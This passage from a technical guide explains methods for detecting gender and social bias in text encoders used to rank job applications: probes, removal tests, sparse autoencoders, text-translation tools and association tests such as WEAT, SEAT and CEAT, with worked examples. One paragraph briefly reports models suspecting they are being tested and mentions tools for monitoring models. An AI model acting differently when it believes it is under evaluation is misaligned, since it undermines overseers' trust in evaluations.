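For example, c could keep a word's identity and discard its context, so that the gain measures what the context contributes. According to Belinkov, later work found this criterion almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's, in theory and in experiments.

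Like information sufficiency, mutual information does not measure how easily the firm's ranking method can detect the property. A useless encoder that scrambled each text reversibly would get the highest possible score, because no vector can contain more information about gender than the text it came from.

Voita and Titov's minimum description length measures this ease of access. Suppose two people both have the vectors of 1,000 applications, half of them from women. Only one knows the applicants' genders and has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The first 100 labels take one bit each. Both people then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to shorten the next part of the message, because a label takes less than one bit if the probe gives it a probability above one half. They retrain the probe as more labels arrive.

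Suppose the other 900 labels take an average of 0.2 bits each with encoder A's vectors and 0.5 with encoder B's. The whole message is then 100 + 180 = 280 bits with A and 100 + 450 = 550 with B. Gender is easier to extract from A's vectors, even if a probe with enough training data would be equally accurate on both. Memorisation also lengthens the message, because a probe that has to learn each case separately needs many labels before its predictions save any bits.

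*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, recommends starting with the simplest probe and reporting results from control tasks, random models and repeated runs. It describes probes as suitable for finding sensitive information in vectors, but warns that a low score does not show that the information is absent.

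### Identity groups

Much of the research on bias assumes that a linear probe is enough to detect a social group. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, presented in April 2026, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer tested this assumption on models including BERT, RoBERTa, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI's embedding models. They averaged each text's token vectors and trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict which groups the text concerned.

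Their eight datasets covered gender in biographies, African American English in tweets, groups mentioned or attacked in real hate speech, and handwritten stereotypes about various groups, including LGBTQ+ people. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a probe finds most of a group's texts with few false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores roughly the share of texts that concern the group, so 0.2 could be well above chance for a rare group. The table gives the linear probe's average scores for seven of the datasets.

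| Dataset | Texts | BERT | OpenAI | Range over all model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Biographies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| WinoQueer | Handwritten stereotypes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| StereoSet | Handwritten stereotypes | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.54–0.99 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Handwritten stereotypes | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.24–0.80 |
| Jigsaw | Hate-speech detection | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.16–0.60 |
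| SBIC | Hate-speech detection | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.08–0.31 |
| ImplicitHate | Hate-speech detection | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11–0.23 |

Across all the results, the linear probe did slightly better than the neural network, but the difference, though statistically significant, was negligible (about 0.08 standard deviations). The network did better on the tweets and on Jigsaw. Its advantage on Jigsaw carried over when it was tested on other datasets, perhaps because Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many examples as the other two hate-speech sets. Schröder and colleagues recommend linear probes as the first choice, especially with little data.

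These results support the claim that a small neural network rarely finds much that a linear probe misses. They do not show that every group is linearly encoded, since both probes scored low on SBIC and ImplicitHate. The vectors may represent those groups poorly, or the labels may be the problem. Annotators of these two datasets labelled only the groups that a text attacked, so a probe that correctly detected a passing mention of another group would be marked wrong. Schröder and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between groups in the same dataset, so a probe with a good average score may still fail to detect some groups.

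The perfect scores need caution too. The gender labels in BIOS came from the pronouns in the biographies, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising "he" and "she". Schröder and colleagues did not run a control task to measure how much their probes could memorise. Dialect is a harder case because no single word identifies it. Several model families scored above 0.9 on the tweets, but OpenAI's embeddings, the best on most other datasets, did no better than guessing. A firm that tested only for gender might wrongly conclude that its encoder handles all groups alike.

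### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe is trained after the encoder is finished, so its success does not show that the encoder, or a ranking based on it, relies on the property. Belinkov describes an experiment in which models were trained on data where every example had the same value of some property. The property could not help with the task, yet probes could still predict it from the models' vectors. How easily a probe can extract a property seems to be a better clue to whether a model uses it than the probe's accuracy. Another study that Belinkov cites found that models' predictions tended to follow properties with a short description length, which means they were easy to extract.

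A removal test gives more direct evidence by deleting the property from the vectors and measuring what changes. Researchers call this amnesic probing. For a linear probe with weights w, the edited vector is

v′ = v − [(v · w) / |w|²] w

This subtracts the part of v that lies along w. In the accountant example, w = (1, 0), so both (3, 4) and (−3, 4) become (0, 4). Suppose the job description has the vector (4, 3). Before the removal, its cosine similarity is 0.96 with the man's vector and 0 with the woman's. Afterwards, it is 0.60 with both. The man had ranked higher because of the first coordinate, which differed only with gender.

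Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe may find the same property along another. The procedure is therefore to train a linear probe, remove its direction and repeat until a new linear probe predicts the property no better than guessing. The firm could then rank its applications again and see which applicants have changed position.

Neither outcome of the test is conclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour may stay the same because it has a redundant copy of the information or another way to reach the same result. Removing the gender direction can also remove information about other properties. If most nurses in the probe's training data are women, the gender direction will partly represent nursing, and deleting it could change the ranking because the vectors then contain less information about experience on a ward. The firm can reduce this problem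 by training the probe on equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. It should also remove the same number of random directions, to see how much any deletion changes the ranking.

Removal tests whether the ranking needs the information. To test whether changing that information alone is enough to alter the score, the tester swaps the part of one vector that lies along w for the corresponding part of another. For example, giving the man's vector the woman's first number turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4), and the score falls from 0.96 to 0.

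### Reading the vectors without labels

A probe can find only properties that someone has thought to label. Other methods start from the vectors or the model alone and produce output that a person can try to interpret.

Perturbed masking measures how much one word affects another's vector. In "The tenant shall pay the rent", the tester hides "pay" and records the vector at its position, then hides "rent" as well and records the vector at the position of "pay" again. The distance between the two vectors is the influence of "rent" on "pay". Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of influences, which a parsing algorithm can turn into a diagram of the sentence's grammar. The tester needs a linguist, or a set of sentences with known grammar, to confirm that the diagram is right.

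Perturbed masking doesn't train a probe, so it avoids memorised labels, but it doesn't show why one word influences another. In "The nurse said she was tired", if "nurse" is already masked, masking "she" as well might change the vector at "nurse" because of a stereotype, or just because "she", like "he", suggests that the other masked word refers to a person. The method also suits BERT better than encoders with one-directional attention, in which later words cannot affect earlier ones.

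Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without being told which are which. The tester writes each statement in two opposite versions, such as "The supplier bears the cost" and "The supplier does not bear the cost". After subtracting the average vector of each version, so that "not" alone does not give the answer away, the tester trains a linear probe to minimise

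(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two versions are true. The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, and the second penalises the probe for giving both a half. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

Braun counts this among the evidence that truth can be read from a model's vectors. But the loss is not defined in terms of truth, and a probe can satisfy it equally well using any property that always differs between the two versions. "The supplier bears the cost" favours the buyer and its opposite favours the supplier, so a probe that detected which party a clause favours could also reach a loss of zero. Even when the direction represents truth, the loss does not show which end is "true". Someone has to check the result against statements whose truth is known, including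 some that the rival property would classify differently.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks each vector into a few parts from a long list. It is a small neural network that first computes a set of activations f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

f = max(0, Av + a)

v̂ = Df + d

Training adjusts A, a, D and d to minimise |v − v̂|² + λ Σ fₖ. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the use of many activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each column of D is a direction in the vector space, called a feature. For a vector with 768 numbers, D might contain 10,000 features, of which 30 are active for a particular application.

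The output is a list of numbered, unnamed features. Rotating the space would rotate the features with it, so their names have to come from the texts. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a description, such as "experience in nursing". The tester can check the description by using it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. If the feature activates only on texts about women nurses, the description is too broad.

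Barez and colleagues list several known problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features and features that change from one training run to the next. They also warn that a model may have a property even if the autoencoder finds no feature for it. Méloux and colleagues include sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. A firm could therefore train the autoencoder twice from different starting points, trust only the features that appear both times, and run the same procedure on an untrained encoder for comparison.

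Some researchers doubt that the decomposition is needed. The usual argument for it is that each neuron in a network responds to several unrelated things. In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes much of this apparent mixing to flaws in older models and weak tools. Cammarata finds that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer of an improved image model are easy to interpret, and makes a similar case for language models. If this is right, a tester could examine the neurons directly, but would still have to name and check each one.

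### Translating vectors into text

Newer tools produce sentences instead of numbered features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. One turns a vector from inside the model into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for bringing the rebuilt vector closer to the original.

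This training does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the two copies on summaries of ordinary text. The rebuilt vectors then account for about 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the originals, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent. The descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it, which is what the firm wants to know about its applications.

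The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting true claims damaged the rebuilt vector more than deleting false ones, but the difference varied too much to be used to verify individual claims.

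Claims about the text are easy to check by reading it, but claims about what the model has inferred, such as that an applicant is probably a woman, are harder to check. One way is to edit the input and see whether the description changes as expected. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test scenarios more realistic, the descriptions less often claimed that the model suspected it was being tested. They also edited descriptions, converted the edits back into vectors and added these to the model's own. In one case, changing the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse" altered the model's poem as intended about half the time.

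A tool of this kind is in effect a very powerful probe. Barez and colleagues warn that it may reconstruct the original text from the vector and infer properties from that text, and they report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and common. For example, if a description calls an applicant a woman, the describing model might have guessed this from the word "netball", even if the encoder made no such connection.

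The Jacobian lens lists words from the model's vocabulary that a vector makes the model more likely to produce, rather than generating free text. It averages over many token positions, some of which add a lot of noise. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that discards the noisiest groups of positions and filters out spurious words. This version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

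The research groups behind many of these methods have adopted more modest goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team said it was moving from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems with a direct practical use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026, away from breaking models down into interpretable components and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses translation into text to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

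These descriptions are most useful to the firm for suggesting what to test. If the descriptions of its applications keep mentioning career breaks, the firm can label a few hundred applications by whether each shows a career break and train a linear probe on them with the controls above. It can then remove the direction the probe finds and see whether the ranking changes.

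## Testing for a suspected bias

A firm that suspects its vectors link gender with competence can run an association test, which compares how close two sets of group words lie to two sets of attribute words. The test needs word lists but no labelled texts. A probe can show that the vectors encode an applicant's gender, but not that they link gender with competence.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

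The standard example is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how much faster people pair concepts they already associate, such as flowers and pleasant words. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

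The tester chooses two equally long lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. Suppose X contains men's names, Y women's names, A "skilled" and "reliable", and B "careless" and "unqualified". Each name w gets a differential association:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

If "James" has cosines of 0.50 and 0.40 with the words in A, and 0.20 and 0.10 with those in B, its score is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.3. Suppose "Peter" scores 0.1, "Anna" −0.1 and "Maria" −0.3. The effect size is

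d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

The means are 0.2 and −0.2, so the numerator is 0.4. The squared scores add up to 0.20, so the sample standard deviation is √(0.20/3) = 0.258, where the divisor is one less than the number of names. The effect size is 0.4/0.258 = 1.55. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size above 0.8 large.

A permutation test then measures how often a random regrouping of the same names would give as big a difference. It uses the sum of s over X minus the sum over Y, which here is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. Four names can form two pairs in six ways:

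| Names in X | Difference |
|---|---|
| James, Peter | 0.8 |
| James, Anna | 0.4 |
| James, Maria | 0 |
| Peter, Anna | 0 |
| Peter, Maria | −0.4 |
| Anna, Maria | −0.8 |

Only the original grouping reaches 0.8, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Even a very large effect size can easily be due to chance when the lists are this short. With three names per list, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, with four it is 1/70, and with five it is 1/252. A tester who requires p < 0.01 therefore needs at least five names per list, however strong the bias.

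The p-value also depends on how the tester computes it. The formula in the original paper counts only regroupings with a larger difference, which would give a p-value of 0 here. In practice, Caliskan and colleagues fitted a bell curve to 100,000 random regroupings, and a bell curve gives about 0.06 in this example. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) counts the regroupings directly and includes ties, as the calculation above does.

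Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on GloVe's static vectors, using word lists from earlier psychological studies. All ten found the same associations that people show. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (effect size d = 1.50), white-associated names were closer than Black-associated names to pleasant words (1.41), and men's names were closer than women's to career words relative to family words (1.81). The career result is close to 1.94, the highest possible effect size with eight names per list.

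These results show that WEAT can detect well-known associations in static vectors. They provide little evidence of how often it misses one, because Caliskan and colleagues chose associations that psychologists had already documented. Using a related score, they also found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender association of 50 occupations and the share of women in each occupation in the United States. Some of the associations such tests detect therefore accurately reflect the workforce, and whether they count as bias depends on the standard the firm has chosen.

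*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises many studies for using short lists and no control words. The firm could run the same test on two arbitrary groups of men's names to see how large a difference arises without a gender contrast. The firm should also publish each name's score. Adding 0.5 to all four scores in the example would leave the effect size at 1.55, but every name would then lie closer to the competence words.

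### Putting the words into sentences

WEAT requires each word to have one vector. A contextual encoder gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so the tester has to choose a sentence and decide whether to use the vector of the word or of the whole sentence.

May and colleagues proposed the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). It inserts each word into templates with little meaning of their own, such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here", and applies WEAT to the sentence vectors. They tested seven encoders. The table compares averaged GloVe vectors with the larger BERT's vectors for the special token at the front of each sentence.

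| Association | GloVe | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects with pleasantness | 1.56 | 0.62 |
| White and Black names with pleasantness | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Men's and women's names with career or family | 1.74 | 0.08 |
| White and Black women's names with the "angry Black woman" stereotype | 0.62 | −0.17 |

All four GloVe results were significant after a correction for the number of tests, but only the flowers result was significant for BERT. This difference may be due to the test rather than to less bias in BERT. Reimers and Gurevych found that cosine similarity between front-token vectors agrees poorly with human ratings of sentence meaning, so a test based on those cosines may miss associations that are present in the vectors.

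Other results suggest that the word lists did not correspond to coherent concepts in the encoders. A test of whether an encoder links men with maths and women with the arts should give a similar result when science replaces maths, but BERT's p-value was 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may not suit these encoders.

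Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used the vector of the inserted word instead of the sentence vector. With the smaller BERT, this change raised the score for men's names and careers from −0.74 to 0.67 and lowered the score for men's names and pleasant words from 0.68 to −0.44. Of 92 tests, 48 per cent gave a significant result in the stereotyped direction for the smaller BERT and 33 per cent for the larger one. Race tests were positive more often than gender tests.

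Some of the early null results came from a programming mistake. Husse and Spitz reran several of these tests in *Mind Your Bias* (2022) and found that May and colleagues' code had used the wrong vectors for the older encoder ELMo. Tan and Celis had built on the same code. After the correction, ELMo's SEAT score for names and careers rose from −0.38 to 1.38, and ELMo went from showing almost no bias to having more significant results than any other model in the comparison.

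BERT's score on the same test rose from −0.34 to 1.05 in the rerun, although the code for BERT was not at fault. Husse and Spitz call the differences for BERT slight and attribute them to cleaned-up templates and a slightly different version of the model, but on this test the conclusion about gender reversed.

### Sampling natural sentences

Guo and Caliskan's Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), from 2021, replaces templates with real sentences. As Husse and Spitz describe it, the tester collects up to 10,000 Reddit comments containing each word on the lists. The test then works as follows:

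1. Draw one comment at random for each word and take the word's vector in that comment.
2. Compute the WEAT effect size from these vectors.
3. Repeat the draw many times to get a distribution of effect sizes.
4. Combine them in a weighted average.

The average uses a random-effects model, a standard method for pooling medical trials whose true effects may differ:

pooled effect = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1/(Vᵢ + τ²)

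Vᵢ is the sampling variance of effect size dᵢ, and τ² is the variance of the true effects between draws. Suppose one draw has an effect size of 0.9 with a variance of 0.05, another has an effect size of 0.1 with a variance of 0.20, and τ² is 0.10. The weights, 1/(Vᵢ + τ²), are 6.67 and 3.33, and the pooled effect is (6.00 + 0.33)/10 = 0.63.

Guo and Caliskan found evidence of every bias they tested for. For the association between men's names and careers, their pooled effect sizes were 1.31 with ELMo, 0.41 with BERT and 0.34 with GPT-2. Husse and Spitz's rerun gave 1.43, 0.35 and 0.03 for the same models. They judge CEAT fairly robust overall, but two tests of stereotypes about Black women changed sign with GPT-2, one of them from −0.19 to 0.48. They attribute the changes to the word lists, in which Guo and Caliskan had shortened compound terms, such as "fried-chicken" to "chicken".

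CEAT's p-values are a poor guide to the size of a bias. For BLOOM, a multilingual text-generating model from 2022, every pooled effect except those for gender was significant, including one of only 0.03. Averaging over thousands of draws makes the result very precise, but only for the contexts of the few names that the draws reuse. Other names might give a different result.

Reddit's users are mostly young, male and American, so the comments bring biases of their own. Bommasani and Liang (2022) argue in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* that a contextual encoder has no single bias score. For example, BERT's vectors for newspaper articles may show a different gender bias from its vectors for posts on a misogynistic forum. The firm can take advantage of this by drawing sentences from its own applications, as long as they contain each word often enough.

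### Using word probabilities

BERT can also fill in blanks, so a tester can measure associations without using cosines. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, propose a log-probability bias score. For the word "lawyer", the tester gives BERT the sentence "___ is a lawyer" and records the probability of "he". The tester then hides the occupation too, giving "___ is a ___", and again records the probability of "he". The association is

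log(probability with "lawyer" / probability with the occupation hidden)

The bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". Suppose BERT gives these probabilities:

| Sentence | he | she |
|---|---|---|
| ___ is a lawyer | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| ___ is a ___ | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The association is log(0.50/0.40) = 0.22 for "he" and log(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 for "she", so the bias score is −0.47. "He" is still more likely than "she", but mentioning a lawyer doubles the probability of "she" and raises the probability of "he" by only 25%.

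Dividing by the second probability, the prior correction, removes BERT's general preference for "he", so the score reflects only what the occupation adds. Whether to remove this preference depends on what the tester wants to know. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, point out that an earlier evaluation of a Dutch model treated a general preference for male pronouns as evidence of bias. In the example, a tester who took that view would omit the correction and get log(0.50/0.20) = 0.92, a bias towards men.

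Kurita and colleagues compared their log-probability score with WEAT on BERT, using five associations from the original WEAT tests. WEAT gave effect sizes between 0.50 and 1.00, none significant at the 0.01 level. Their score gave effect sizes between 0.85 and 1.13, all significant. They conclude that their method is more sensitive.

The comparison was not quite fair. The WEAT lists contained names, and only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary. With five names in each list, only the two most extreme of the 252 possible groupings are significant at 0.01. Even GloVe's result on the race test was not significant with these shortened lists. The log-probability test used common words such as "he", "she", "black" and "white" instead of names. On race, WEAT's effect size was larger than the log-probability test's, 1.00 to 0.89.

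The score may also reflect something other than stereotypes. Kurita and colleagues found that BERT associated 80.0 per cent of positive character traits and 78.9 per cent of negative ones more strongly with "he" than with "she". Despite the prior correction, BERT may simply connect "he" with descriptions of character in general, rather than being biased in favour of men.

When Husse and Spitz repeated the flowers and insects test with simplified word lists, the effect size fell from the published 0.87 to 0.41 and was no longer significant. This was partly because the attribute list had changed from nouns to adjectives, since keeping the nouns gave 0.63. The full original word lists gave only 0.09. The race result was more stable with the simplified lists, at 0.91 compared with the published 0.89, but it halved with the full ones.

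Some evidence also supports this kind of test. In 15 studies with 12 variants of BERT, Bao found that the Fill-Mask Association Test, a later test based on word probabilities, reproduced known findings about people's attitudes and stereotypes.

A firm can use these tests only if its encoder can still fill in blanks. Many recent encoders come from models that predict the next word instead, and many suppliers provide only the finished vectors. A firm can sometimes test the model its encoder was built from, but contrastive training may have changed the associations since then.

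### Comparing pairs of sentences

StereoSet, described earlier, measures how often a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite. CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia and colleagues, covers nine characteristics and compares whole sentences that differ in only a few words. An invented pair might be "Older applicants cannot learn new software" and "Younger applicants cannot learn new software". The tester hides each of the five shared words in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives them:

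score(sentence) = Σ log P(shared word | rest of the sentence)

If the sentence about older applicants scores −9.1 and the one about younger applicants −9.6, the model favours the stereotype in this pair. The final result is the percentage of pairs in which this happens, where 50% is neutral. Leaving "older" and "younger" out of the scores keeps the result from depending on which word is more common.

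Neither dataset requires the firm to label its own texts, but both rely on a form of labelling. Crowdworkers wrote the sentences, and people decided which ones expressed a stereotype. By using the datasets, the firm adopts their judgement of which stereotypes matter and how people express them.

This judgement was not always sound. According to Delobelle and colleagues, a 2021 review by Blodgett and others found ambiguities, unstated assumptions and faulty data in both sets. Such faults could distort the result. For example, if a pair contrasted "Older applicants forget their passwords" with "Younger applicants were forgetting their passwords", the model might prefer the first sentence because its grammar is simpler. Adding more pairs with the same fault would make the result more precise without making it more valid.

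### How far the tests agree

Two tests that measure the same bias should rank biases or encoders in roughly the same order. Husse and Spitz ran eight bias tests on five models and correlated the scores from different tests.

| Methods compared | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT with sentence vectors, and with word vectors | 0.84 | −0.44 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| SEAT with sentence vectors, and CEAT | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
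| SEAT with word vectors, and CEAT | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

For ELMo the methods agree well. For BERT, a bias that looks strong with sentence vectors tends to look weak with word vectors. The log-probability score, which was available only for BERT, had correlations of 0.23, −0.14 and −0.12 with the other three methods. Each correlation is based on only eight points, so one below about 0.7 in magnitude could easily be due to chance. The data are too few to show that the methods conflict, but they also give no firm reason to substitute one method for another.

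Delobelle and colleagues examined smaller choices within a single method. They drew 20 random sets of occupations, measured the gender bias of each set with BERT, and checked whether different templates ranked the sets the same way. The table gives the correlations for three pairs of templates.

| Templates | Front token's vector | Word's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the ___" and "That is the ___" | 0.55 | 0.97 |
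| "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| "This is the ___" and "The ___ is a person" | −0.33 | 0.83 |

Replacing "this" with "that" should not affect a gender bias, but with the front token's vector, the correlation between the two sets of results is only 0.55. The word's own vector gives much more stable results, though changing the word order still lowers the agreement considerably. Pooling also affects the results. Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces gives nearly the same results as using only the first piece (0.92), but neither agrees with the front token's vector.

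They also compared methods across five BERT-like models. SEAT and Tan and Celis's version of it had a correlation of 0.81, whereas Husse and Spitz found −0.44 across different biases in BERT. The correlation between CrowS-Pairs and the log-probability score was 0.03. These figures are even less certain because, with only five models, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

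The two studies recommend different methods. Delobelle and colleagues advise against most tests based on vectors. They recommend using word probabilities, along with Tan and Celis's test and a check of actual decisions. Husse and Spitz found cosine tests more robust than the one probability test they tried, and recommend word vectors over sentence vectors. They prefer group terms such as "woman" for gender, since names also suggest age and ethnicity. They prefer names for race, because there is often no suitable single-word group term.

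The choice of test depends partly on how the firm uses the encoder. If it ranks applications by the cosine similarity of mean-pooled vectors, a bias in those cosines can affect the ranking directly, whichever words BERT predicts for a blank. The firm should therefore test with the same pooling and similarity score, on sentences that resemble its applications. It should choose the word lists and templates before seeing any results and report the scores for all of them, so that it can't keep trying templates until one gives the result it wants.

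### Repairing the score

*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) shows that WEAT's effect size can fall when bias gets stronger, because it depends on how much scores vary within each list. Suppose two occupations in one list both score 0.1 for closeness to male words, and two in the other list both score −0.1. The effect size is 1.73, the highest possible with four words. If one of the scores of 0.1 rises to 0.9, the effect size falls to 1.26, although the words are now more strongly gendered.

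In their own, more dramatic example from BERT, they report that replacing some occupations with more strongly stereotyped ones reduced the effect size from 1.73 to about zero. This cannot be right as described, because if both words in one list lean further towards men than both words in the other, the effect size cannot be less than 1. The criticism still holds, as the simpler example shows.

WEAT can also miss a bias that affects both lists equally. If the two occupations in each list score 0.2 and 0.4, the effect size is 0, even though all four occupations lie closer to male words. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues call this a skew, and use "stereotype" for a bias in which some words lean towards one group and others towards the other group.

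They propose a score called SAME, which is sensitive to both. It uses one list W of words that ought to be neutral, such as occupations, and two lists of group words. The tester scales the group words' vectors to length 1 and averages each list to get m for men and f for women. Then

SAME = mean of |cos(w, m − f)| over W

Suppose m − f points in the direction (1, 0), "accountant" has the vector (3, 4) and "nurse" has (−3, 4). Their cosines with m − f are 0.6 and −0.6, and SAME is 0.6. If both occupations had the vector (3, 4), SAME would still be 0.6, but WEAT's effect size would be undefined because the standard deviation would be zero. The tester can tell the two cases apart by averaging the signed cosines, which gives 0 for the first case, a pure stereotype, and 0.6 for the second, a pure skew.

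To check the scores against a known bias, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues created 330 biased versions of BERT. They gave each of 258 occupations a chosen probability of appearing with "he" and trained BERT on sentences with those proportions. On average, the cosine scores for individual occupations explained about 40 per cent of the variation in the chosen probabilities, but the figure differed greatly between models. WEAT and SAME did equally well here because, within one model, their scores for single words differ only by a constant factor.

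BERT's probabilities for "he" and "she" followed the planted bias more closely than the cosine scores did. This was to be expected, since the training had changed exactly those probabilities, and the researchers had discarded models whose probabilities did not follow the bias well. The cosine scores often reflected a real bias only weakly, which matters more for an encoder that people use through its cosines.

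SAME also needs a baseline, because it ignores signs and so random variation never cancels out. Two random directions in a space with 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so a SAME score of 0.03 is no evidence of bias. Real vectors are not random, so the firm would get a better baseline by replacing the group words with two arbitrary lists of words.

### Checking the test itself

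A better formula does not guarantee that a score measures social bias. Bommasani and Liang take eight checks from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly.

| Check | Question for the tester |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the score pass simple sanity checks, such as linking "businesswoman" with women? |
| Content validity | Does the formula match the definition of bias? |
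| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with other credible measures of the same bias? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts, such as the share of women in an occupation? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it help to answer research questions, such as whether training strengthens a bias? |
| Consequential validity | Does using the score have good effects? |
| Agreement between annotators | Do people who supply judgements for the score agree with each other? |
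| Sensitivity | Does the score stay stable when word lists or settings change? |

Content validity is the easiest to check, because checking it requires only the formula. One earlier measure, the mean average cosine, adds a word's similarities to the different groups instead of comparing them. If "scientist" has a cosine of 0.4 with "man" and 0.2 with "woman", the measure reflects their sum, 0.6, rather than their difference, 0.2. It would give the same result if both cosines were 0.3. When Bommasani and Liang compared the mean average cosine with changes in women's employment between 1900 and 2000, the rank correlation was −0.65, while WEAT's was 0.71.

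One measure of bias requires the tester to specify what an unbiased result would be. It converts the associations with each group into shares and adds up the absolute differences from a chosen set of reference shares. For example, associations of 0.3 with men and 0.2 with women become shares of 0.6 and 0.4. If the reference shares are 0.5 and 0.5, the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the reference is a workforce that is 60 per cent male, the bias is 0. The results differ because each reference reflects a different standard of fairness. Most other scores assume such a standard without stating it.

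Bommasani and Liang's measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the historical employment data, higher than any earlier measure. On data from 2010, its correlation for gender was only 0.42, compared with 0.51 for WEAT. Its rankings changed little when they shortened the lists of group words to three. However, they designed the tests as well as the measure. The employment comparisons also used static vectors, so those comparisons do not establish that the measure works for contextual encoders.

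Their results suggest that lowering a bias score may not repair an encoder. They examined eight attempts to remove gender, racial or religious bias from static vectors. Each attempt lowered its target score, but their own measure rose in six cases, stayed the same in one and fell in one. In one case the target score fell from 0.191 to 0.083 while theirs rose from 0.009 to 0.016. A firm could not tell whether that repair had helped without knowing which score was right.

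### When a test finds nothing

May and colleagues stress that WEAT and SEAT can detect a bias but cannot show that none exists. The encoders learned from ordinary text with nothing to prevent them from picking up its biases, so one would expect them to be biased, and a null result is weak evidence that they are not. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives more weight to null results from automatically generated tests, treating a search that finds no biases as some evidence of their absence.

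A null result also depends on the tester's choice of words. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues cite earlier work by Ethayarajh and others showing that a tester can pick attribute words that make a bias statistically insignificant. A supplier wanting to call its encoder unbiased could try several lists and publish the one that showed the least bias. The firm should ask for the supplier's lists and also run the test with its own.

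Before interpreting a null result, the firm needs to know that the test can detect an association. It can check this with a positive control, which tests for an association that the encoder almost certainly has, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects. When May and colleagues gave BERT single words instead of sentences, even this test was not significant, with an effect size of 0.22. The same version of the test gave −0.11 for white and Black names, but this is poor evidence about racial bias because the test could barely distinguish flowers from insects.

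If the firm has access to the model's parameters, it can also plant a bias, as in the experiment with 330 versions of BERT. It could train copies of its encoder on sentences that pair "careless" with women's names 55, 60 or 70 per cent of the time and with men's names otherwise. If the association test detects only the 70 per cent version, a null result on the original encoder does not rule out a weaker bias. A planted bias may be easier to detect than a natural one, because brief training on simple sentences may store it in a simpler form.

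Even a sensitive test covers only the words and groups on its lists. A firm that finds no link between women's names and carelessness has learned nothing about bias against applicants who write in a regional dialect or mention a career break.

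## Searching for biases nobody has listed

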